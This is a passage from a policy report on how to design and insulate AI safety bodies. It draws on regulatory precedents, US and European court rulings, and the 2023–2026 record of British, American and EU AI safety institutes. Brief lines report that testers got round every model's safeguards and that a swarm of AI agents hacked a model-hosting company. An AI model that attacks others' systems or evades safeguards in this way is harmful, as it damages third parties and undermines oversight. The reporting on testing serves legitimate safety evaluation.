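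The House voted 307 to 111 for repeal in November 2017, and Congress abolished the board the following February in a larger budget law. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that repeal would raise Medicare spending by $17.5 billion between 2022 and 2027. That estimate was very uncertain, and it was based on a forecast of cuts that had not yet taken effect.

### Tightening the ozone treaty without a new treaty

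Most treaties change slowly because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a faster route for chemicals it already controls. Its member countries may adjust the limits and deadlines for these chemicals at a meeting, based on assessments by expert panels. The treaty's secretariat must circulate any proposal six months before the meeting. Countries must try to reach consensus, but two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

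The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, members agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* reports that the 1992 adjustments took effect in September 1993, while the formal amendment agreed at the same meeting needed ratifications and did not take effect until June 1994.

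In 2007 the members used the same route for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many manufacturers had adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs. Developing countries could previously have kept production at its 2015 level until 2040. The adjustment required them to freeze production in 2013 and then reduce it in steps, with cuts averaging 97.5 per cent in the final decade. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* estimated that this would reduce their emissions by 58 per cent.

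The faster route cannot add a new chemical. Controlling hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, therefore required an amendment. Members agreed to it in 2016, but the US Senate did not approve it until 2022. An AI treaty with the same two routes could quickly lower the threshold for a test already on its list, but would respond slowly to an unfamiliar danger. Its founders could reduce this problem by listing broad categories, such as help with biological weapons, instead of particular tests.

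Members have adjusted the Montreal Protocol less often as it has aged. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from five meetings in the 1990s but only two since, in 2007 and 2018. The controls stayed in force between adjustments because members did not have to renew them. The 2018 adjustment slightly loosened the rules by allowing small amounts of HCFCs for uses such as servicing old fire-fighting equipment, so members can also use the procedure to correct a rule that is too strict.

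The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. Large chemical firms could sell substitutes, and a shared fund helped developing countries pay to switch. Members have made all their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a powerful country would obey an adjustment it had voted against. Such a country could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

### Electricity: the industry drafts and the regulator approves

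In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At the time, American utilities voluntarily followed the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body. A task force had recommended compulsory rules in 1998, but Congress did not pass a law until 2005. NERC now drafts the standards and enforces them with fines that can exceed $1 million a day, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it.

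Anyone can suggest a new standard to NERC. A team made up mostly of industry experts writes the draft, which needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote of utilities, large customers and other groups. NERC's independent trustees then send it to FERC. FERC can approve it, send it back or order NERC to draft a standard on a particular subject, but cannot write one itself. If FERC does nothing, the existing standard stays in place. Utilities pay NERC's costs and pass them on to customers, and FERC approves NERC's budget.

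FERC can order a draft, so NERC cannot keep a subject off the agenda, but NERC still has a lot of control over the content. A weak draft is usually better than leaving things as they are, especially when no standard exists, so FERC has often approved a draft while ordering NERC to improve it. In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards and ordered changes to 56 of those 83.

Cyber security standards show how slow this can be. FERC approved eight of them in January 2008 and ordered many changes. NERC made the changes in stages, and FERC did not approve the version that dealt with the last of them until November 2013. Utilities had to comply with that version from July 2016, more than eight years after the original order.

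The early standards also let each utility decide which of its facilities were critical. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer complained that only 29 per cent of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified any. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in 2011 that the standards left out commonly recommended security controls and that the timetable was too slow for the risk. Later versions set fixed criteria for critical facilities, but GAO found in 2019 that the standards did not fully cover federal guidance and that FERC had not assessed the risk of a coordinated attack on many smaller sites.

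NERC took even longer to require power plants to prepare for cold weather. After plants froze in Texas and neighbouring states in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later another freeze in Texas cut power to millions of homes and killed more than 200 people. The first compulsory requirements took effect in April 2023. Two months earlier, FERC had approved a tougher standard but ordered NERC to tighten it because some of the exceptions were too vague.

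NERC can work much faster under a deadline. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a large electrical substation in California. In March 2014, after the attack had become national news, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

The industry's vote has been another obstacle. In 2010 FERC required NERC to change its procedures so that utilities could not vote down a standard that FERC had ordered. NERC's trustees first used the resulting power in 2024, for a standard on how solar and wind farms should behave during grid disturbances.

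Letting utilities write the first draft makes sense because they know their equipment and a badly designed rule could itself cause a blackout. The country has also had no uncontrolled blackout as large as that of 2003 since the standards became compulsory, though nobody can say how much of this is due to the standards. The same arrangement in AI would leave even more to the industry, because developers have a larger lead in expertise over any regulator and their products change much faster than power grids.

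### FINRA: a supervisor that can rewrite the rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Like NERC, it is a self-regulatory organisation, but its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has more power than FERC. The SEC can add to, delete from or replace FINRA's rules, so it can introduce a rule itself if FINRA will not.

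FINRA normally starts the process by sending a proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve or reject it by a legal deadline. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved, so the SEC cannot block a proposal by failing to act, even one that loosens a rule. Brokers' fees and fines pay for FINRA's work. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so they cannot escape its rules by resigning.

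The SEC has rarely used its power to rewrite the rules, and in 1990 a court struck down an attempt to use it to regulate shareholders' voting rights. The power works mostly as a threat, which helps give FINRA a reason to propose rules that the SEC will accept. NERC has less to fear, because the most FERC can do about a weak draft is order another.

Close supervision does not always prevent capture. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had seen signs that dealers were keeping their profit margins artificially wide and had failed to act. The association had to give its regulatory arm more independence and bring more outsiders onto its boards.

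Several plans for an AI body are modeled on FINRA, and *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) examines how well FINRA's design would suit AI. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, but the paper notes concerns that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest. It also points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon would.

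### Accounting standards without an enforcer

The International Accounting Standards Board writes rules for how companies report their finances, but it cannot make any company follow them. Governments and stock-market regulators decide whether to adopt its standards. If they do nothing, companies keep using the existing rules.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recommends this board as a model for AI. In his account, bodies representing the accounting profession set up its predecessor in 1973, and it remained "a club" until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. The current board replaced it in 2001. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had an indirect say in appointments, by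 formally approving the foundation's trustees, who choose the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

The board gets its money from national contributions, accounting firms and sales of its publications. Gadinis presents the 2001 separation as a success, and the spread of the standards supports him. But his article is a short argument for a particular plan and leaves out what happened when governments wanted weaker rules.

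A government that can refuse a standard, or adopt only part of it, can force changes without having the right to amend it. In October 2008, European governments wanted banks to be able to stop valuing some investments at collapsing market prices. The European Commission threatened to remove part of the International Accounting Standards Board's rules on valuing investments from EU law. Within days, the board suspended its usual consultation and made the change, letting banks backdate it to July.

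The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which Gadinis describes as the American version of the same design, gave way in a similar dispute. A compulsory levy on listed companies has paid for it since 2002, so neither Congress nor the accounting firms could easily cut off its money. But secure funding did not protect it from Congress, which could write accounting rules itself. In March 2009 members of a House committee threatened to change the rules on valuing assets at market prices by law, and the board relaxed its guidance three weeks later.

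A board that gave way on a proposal could revive it later. In 1993 the American board proposed that companies should count employee share options as an expense. Technology companies objected, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan. The board settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost in notes to their accounts. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 made investors angry about misleading accounts. The board then returned to the idea and made the expense compulsory in 2004.

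### Why the payment board failed and others lasted

The table compares the powers and funding of these bodies.

| Body | Who can start a rule | Who can change the draft | If the approver does nothing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-closure commissions | Defense secretary, once Congress authorises a round | The commission, but not Congress | The closures go ahead | Congress |
| Medicare payment board | The board or the health secretary, once spending triggers it | Congress, if it saves as much | The cuts go ahead | Medicare's trust funds |
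| Montreal Protocol | Any member country | The members together | Existing limits stay | Member governments |
| NERC | Anyone may ask, and FERC may order a draft | NERC, but not FERC | The old standard stays | Utilities and their customers |
| FINRA | FINRA or the SEC | FINRA or the SEC | The proposal takes effect after a deadline | Brokers |
| International Accounting Standards Board | The board | The board, though governments can leave parts out | Existing rules stay | Governments, accounting firms and customers |

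The bodies that lasted did regular work that powerful groups wanted. Utilities and brokers had reason to prefer rules from their own organisations to rules written entirely by a federal agency. Investors who compare companies in different countries benefit from common accounting rules, and chemical firms that had invested in substitutes gained from tighter limits on the old products. A strong procedure was not enough for a body to survive. The payment board had perhaps the strongest procedure on paper but never made a proposal. The accounting board has lasted 25 years with no power over governments.

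Nobody in a similar position stood to lose from the payment board's repeal. Doctors and home-care companies knew that the board might cut their income, while the taxpayers it was supposed to help would each have saved very little. The base-closure commissions also imposed concentrated losses, but they published their lists within months, so the fight over each list was short. The payment board's opponents had almost eight years to organise against cuts that had not happened, and its supporters could not point to any savings.

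The slow growth of Medicare spending was partly to blame, and a board with nothing to do may not have been worth keeping. But the founders could have given it other work, such as publishing yearly proposals that Congress could ignore until the trigger came. An AI body that had to wait for a serious accident or a measured level of danger before making its first proposal would risk the same problem. It should start with useful routine work, such as maintaining common tests that developers and insurers rely on.

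Industry support has a drawback, however, because companies are most likely to support a body whose rules they find acceptable. NERC survived several changes of government but took more than a decade to require power plants to prepare for cold weather. A supervisor that could write a rule when the industry's draft is late or weak, as the SEC can, would reduce this problem as long as it stayed interested. If the supervisor might lose interest, the law could let an independent safety body order the industry to produce a draft by a fixed date, and put the safety body's own text into force temporarily if the industry missed the deadline.

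## Court rulings on how far a body can be insulated

If a safety body could order an industry to draft rules, its members would need protection from politicians who might dismiss them for giving unwelcome orders. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made that protection unavailable to most federal regulators.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

For ninety years Congress had relied on an earlier case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The FTC has five members who serve seven-year terms, and its founding law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one member, William Humphrey, two years into his term without giving a reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In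 *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It accepted that presidents could dismiss purely executive officials at will, but described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, members of at least eight agencies sued over similar dismissals. A district court ruled for Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor*, decided in 1935, had concerned the same agency and the same law. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling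 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* that would have protected her.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president. A president needs officials to help him, but voters can hold him responsible for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first government departments. He considered all the FTC powers he listed to be executive: making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and judging them in its own proceedings, and suing for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

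The majority also argued that shielding an agency from the president tends to make it more dependent on Congress. This matters for a body that proposes rules, because Congress may be the approver that has lost interest.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating commissions with protection from dismissal since 1887. She thought continuity and impartiality mattered as well as accountability, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. She added that without this protection, rules on party balance fail as well as fixed terms, because a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. The FTC had two members left when the Court ruled.

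Supporters of the ruling, such as Caruso (2026) in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, object that these officials could set policy, prosecute and judge disputes with no meaningful check. That objection is much weaker against a body that can only make recommendations.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the vote was five to four. The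 law allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause", and the majority held that this entitled Cook to see the evidence and answer it before he decided.

The Supreme Court majority did not fully define "cause", but it set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It reasoned that without this threshold, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for removing a governor, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

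It also held that the protection itself is constitutional, mainly because of history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that answered largely to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted the first to be able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Kydland and Prescott made a similar argument about inflation almost two centuries later. The Fed still sets its own budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help set its policy.

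Hamilton's argument would also support protecting an AI safety body, and Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy. But the majority relied on a tradition going back to the founding, and an AI regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

Housing an AI regulator inside the Fed would probably not insulate it from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is housed there, but in *Seila Law* (2020) the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that it is unsettled how much executive power even the Fed's own governors may use while they are protected from removal.

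### Could a body that only recommends keep its protection?

The majority left one part of *Humphrey's Executor* in place. An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be under the president's control, and Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work. The majority cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue lawbreakers from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress legislate. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, added that Congress can enlist experts to advise it. So Congress could probably protect the members of a body that studied frontier models, published its findings and drafted rules for Congress to pass.

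It is much less clear whether that body could investigate developers. Elsewhere in the opinion, Roberts called investigative powers "quintessentially executive" and counted the FTC's investigations of companies among its executive functions. The purpose of an investigation may explain the difference. The FTC looks for companies that have broken the law, whereas an adviser to Congress would investigate whether the law needs changing. But a single test of a frontier model could serve both purposes.

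Giving the body power to compel disclosure makes the problem harder, because the majority said that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A body that could order a developer to hand over its records might fit that description. It could instead ask a congressional committee, which can issue subpoenas for its own inquiries, to demand the records. But the body would then lose access to records whenever the committee was no longer willing to demand them.

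Sotomayor's dissent adds to the doubt. It lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and cannot fine anyone, among the agencies that would probably come under the president's control. Dissenting judges often emphasise how far a ruling might reach, and the majority did not discuss that board. Still, the National Transportation Safety Board has similar powers, including the power to issue subpoenas, so its members' positions also look insecure.

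Legal commentary also leaves the matter unsettled. National Law Review highlights the same surviving sentence about executive power. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad". *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the California Law Review, contrasts the ruling with *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Court upheld job protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. The table roughly estimates how the ruling would apply to different AI bodies.

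| What the body can do | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Advise Congress and publish reports | Probably |
| Recommend rules to an agency that must reply | Perhaps |
| Compel developers to provide records or access | Doubtful |
| Make proposals that bind developers unless Congress rejects them | Very unlikely |
| Make binding rules, impose fines or sue | No |

Proposals that take effect unless rejected are near the bottom because they would bind companies without a new law. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court has treated rules that agencies make under powers from Congress as executive. An exclusive right of initiative would face a similar problem. Congress cannot permanently stop its members from introducing bills, so the right could cover only agency rules. A protected body could then stop the president's officials from changing a rule, and the Court's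 current majority would probably see that as reducing his power.

The safest place for a protected adviser is the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office already operates. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not decide on budget cuts that the president had to carry out, because Congress could remove him. An AI body built this way would be well protected from the White House but not from Congress, which could cut its budget or abolish it.

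### Would every new federal AI regulator answer to the White House?

The president would almost certainly have to be able to remove the members of a regulator that wrote and enforced binding rules. If Congress protected them from removal anyway, a court would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest of the law in place, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. Congress might therefore create a powerful regulator that it intended to be independent but that the president controls.

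Gorsuch warned that such a mistake would be hard to undo. Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority, but if the president vetoes a bill to take it back, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses. Congress could guard against this by specifying in the law that the regulator's powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection. But developers would then have a strong reason to sue, because winning would end the regulator's powers over them.

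The claim is too broad if it covers every federal body working on AI, since a body that advises Congress could stay outside the president's control. Jones Day also points out that the ruling does not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, though it invites arguments that the president may dismiss them too. A regulator might keep some expertise and continuity through its permanent staff, but their job protection is also shrinking. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that removes the ordinary protections against dismissal from tens of thousands more posts.

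Losing legal protection from removal may matter less in practice than in law. Sotomayor noted that the FTC's priorities changed with each new president even when its members had that protection. Nixon also influenced the Fed despite its protection. Presidential control can even speed up a slow regulator when the president cares about safety. But it leaves the regulator unprotected in the case that matters most here, when the president has lost interest in safety or sided with the developers.

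The AI bills now before Congress can therefore give a body either members protected from removal or enforcement powers. They could also divide the work, as Congress did in air safety, by having a protected body recommend rules to an agency under the president that enforces them.

### Private rule-makers

Congress might try to avoid the problem by giving the work to a genuinely private body, whose board the president does not appoint. Courts allow such a body to propose rules, but a public body must have the final say. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

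Lawsuits over horse racing rules have tested how much control a government agency must have over a private body that writes rules. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2022 that this was unconstitutional, because the FTC could check whether the rules fitted the law but could not change them on policy grounds. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to add to, change or cancel the authority's rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the new arrangement for making rules but rejected the authority's power to enforce them. Two other appeals courts had sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider, after upholding a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company did much of the calculation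 but a federal commission made the decisions.

An appeals court in Washington found a similar limit on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. It ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion can put a broker out of business at once and a later review might come too late. The court did not stop FINRA from writing rules or from continuing its case against the firm.

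These limits make the right to propose rules much less useful to a private body. If its supervisor can rewrite any rule, the body cannot protect an old rule by refusing to propose a change. The supervisor may also be an agency whose members the president can dismiss. The private body would still have its own staff and money, and could object publicly when the supervisor weakened a rule.

Calling a body private is not enough to insulate it either. Congress described the board that oversees company auditors as a private corporation, but the SEC appointed its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case about the board, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down some of its members' protection from dismissal. A private AI body would need a board that federal officials did not choose. Universities, insurers and engineering societies could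 nominate members, though developers might then try to influence those organisations.

### State bodies

*Slaughter* concerns the federal president, so it does not decide how much control a governor must have over a state agency. State constitutions differ widely on this. California's constitution creates a five-member Public Utilities Commission, and the governor appoints its members to staggered six-year terms. The governor cannot dismiss them, but the legislature can remove a member for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption if two-thirds of each house agree. The commission also sets rates and fines companies. Congress can no longer give a federal agency both enforcement powers and members whom the president cannot freely dismiss.

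A large state could give an AI body similar protection, and a rule on testing in California would reach most of the leading American developers. But Congress can override state law, so developers who failed to weaken a protected state body could ask Congress to end its authority over AI safety altogether. A state would also struggle to assess dangers that depend on classified information.

### The European Union and Britain

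European law limits an agency's discretion more than its independence. The main rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices, and an Italian steel company challenged the charges it had to pay. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. In 2014 the Court relaxed this rule somewhat by allowing the EU's securities agency to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in emergencies. It stressed that the law set precise conditions for a ban.

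This doctrine makes it hard to give an EU agency broad power to write AI rules, but it allows an agency wide latitude to propose them. The EU's financial agencies already draft detailed technical standards for the Commission to adopt. Before rejecting or changing a draft, the Commission must send it back with reasons. An AI agency could propose rules in the same way.

National data-protection authorities have much stronger protection. EU law requires them to act with "complete independence", and in *Commission v Germany* (2010), case C-518/07, the Court of Justice ruled that German state governments could not supervise the authorities that monitored private companies. The Court held that even the risk of political influence was unacceptable, because an authority might adjust its decisions to please the government. Germany argued that democracy required ministers to oversee officials. The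 Court replied that parliaments could still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports, and that courts could review its decisions.

In 2014 the Court also ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data-protection commissioner's term early by replacing his office with a new authority. A government therefore cannot avoid the independence requirement by reorganising the body. Data-protection authorities can also impose fines, so a European body can have both enforcement powers and protected members. However, their independence rests on the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights, which do not mention AI safety. The AI Act requires national regulators to act "independently, impartially and without bias", which seems weaker than complete independence, and an ordinary EU law could change it.

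Britain offers the least legal protection, because Parliament can abolish any public body by statute and judges cannot strike that statute down. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish or merge a long list of bodies by order, with Parliament's approval. The Audit Commission, which oversaw audits of English local councils, closed in 2015 after a separate Act abolished it. Less than ten years later, ministers announced plans for a new national office to repair a local audit system that had broken down.

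British courts can still make ministers obey a law until Parliament changes it, as they did over the plans for meeting carbon budgets. The founders of a British AI body could therefore write precise duties and deadlines into its statute. A minister who lost interest would then have to meet them or ask Parliament to change the law.

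## The record of AI safety bodies, 2023 to 2026

Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart has its own statute to protect it. Governments founded both in November 2023, when political interest in AI safety was at a peak, and both have continued to work as that interest fell and then returned. Newer bodies in Brussels and at the United Nations have existed for part of the same cycle. These bodies have a short record, but it is the only direct evidence of what AI safety bodies do when politicians lose interest.

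### How interest rose, fell and returned

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm from AI. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

Government interest in AI safety fell in early 2025. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to report the results of safety tests. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, though one of Britain's objections was that it said too little about national security. In the spring of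 2026, AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* described the United States, the EU and Britain as retreating from AI rules, but its British example was an abandoned plan on copyright, which has little to do with safety.

Interest was already returning by then. Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and in May the White House was considering whether the government should vet new models before release (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review, about 17 months after he had revoked Biden's order (PPC Land, 2026, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers later signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier" (Townhall,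 2026, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*).

Public opinion moved much less than government policy did. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. American polls on the environment followed a similar pattern. The fall in 2025 came mainly from a change in what governments wanted. The public was worried but not paying close attention, and did little to prevent it.

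Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest more alarm, but they are harder to interpret. Townhall, an opinion column, cites two polls without naming the pollsters. In one, from September, most respondents wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, and in the other, 63 per cent believed that the technology could destroy humanity. In the midterm elections that November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choices. Some of those voters were probably concerned about local data centres rather than the safety of frontier models.

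Members of both parties in the House have since formed an AI safety caucus, but renewed interest doesn't guarantee a new institution. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

### Britain's institute kept testing

The table shows what the main bodies could do. None had an exclusive right to propose rules, so their record provides more evidence about insulation and persistence than about the power to propose.

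| Body | Legal basis | Access to frontier models | What it may propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | Voluntary agreements | Advice to ministers |
| US institute | Unit of a federal standards agency | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with tasks under the AI Act | Legal power to demand it since August 2026 | Codes of practice, and drafts for the Commission |
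| EU scientific panel | AI Act | May ask the Commission to demand information | Alerts about dangerous models |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | None of its own | Reports that do not prescribe policy |

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. These dangers had been central to the institute's work from the beginning, so its focus changed less than the new name suggested.

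The institute's funding also continued. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240 million. The budget tables of DSIT, the science and technology ministry it belongs to, spread this over four years at £60 million a year. This is about 9 per cent less than the £66 million for 2025–26, with no later increase for inflation. Under a four-year plan, the institute does not have to argue for its budget every year, but the ministry or the Treasury could still revise the plan.

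Before the downturn, the British and American institutes had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In December 2025, well into the downturn, the British institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined. Doing so took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Those figures would be useful to a government writing a rule about safeguards.

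The institute did not draft that rule because ministers had given it the job of producing evidence. In November 2024 ministers were planning a bill that would make developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a separate public body. The institute kept testing through the downturn, but ministers had still not introduced the bill by September 2026. Founders who leave the statute until later may find that the government is no longer willing to pursue it.

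### The American institute changed subject, then fell silent

The US Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The institute came closest to proposing rules with its voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which it issued in two drafts, the second in January 2025.

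In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on security and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. CAISI continued to publish reports, including two in September 2025 and May 2026 on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised it for publicly exposing those models' security flaws. This research was useful, but it was also the kind least likely to annoy American developers or the White House.

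CAISI kept its access to models after the change of president and later widened it. It renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it could now test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Hatheway objected that an agency is not an independent evaluator if it depends on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

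A month later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. The order had assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

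Five months later, in November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the institute was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of Britain's. The institute had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

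White House officials had meanwhile taken more control of the institute's work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

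The institute published throughout the period of low interest and stopped when the White House began to care about frontier models again. This timing fits poorly with the theory that neglect is the main danger. A founder who planned only for neglect would miss the risk that a body without insulation may be left alone while its subject seems unimportant, then lose its freedom once its findings matter.

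Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Budd, a Republican, accepted that the security agencies' expertise was needed and asked only that the institute publish where possible. But the government had not published even the framework for its reviews by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Outsiders cannot judge whether a secret framework is too strict or too lax, and the institute cannot easily persuade Congress to adopt a rule if the evidence for it is classified.

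### Brussels and the United Nations

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, paid from the Commission's budget. It was not independent of the commissioners.

The EU AI Office's main product during the downturn was a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assessing severe risks before release and reporting serious incidents, within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

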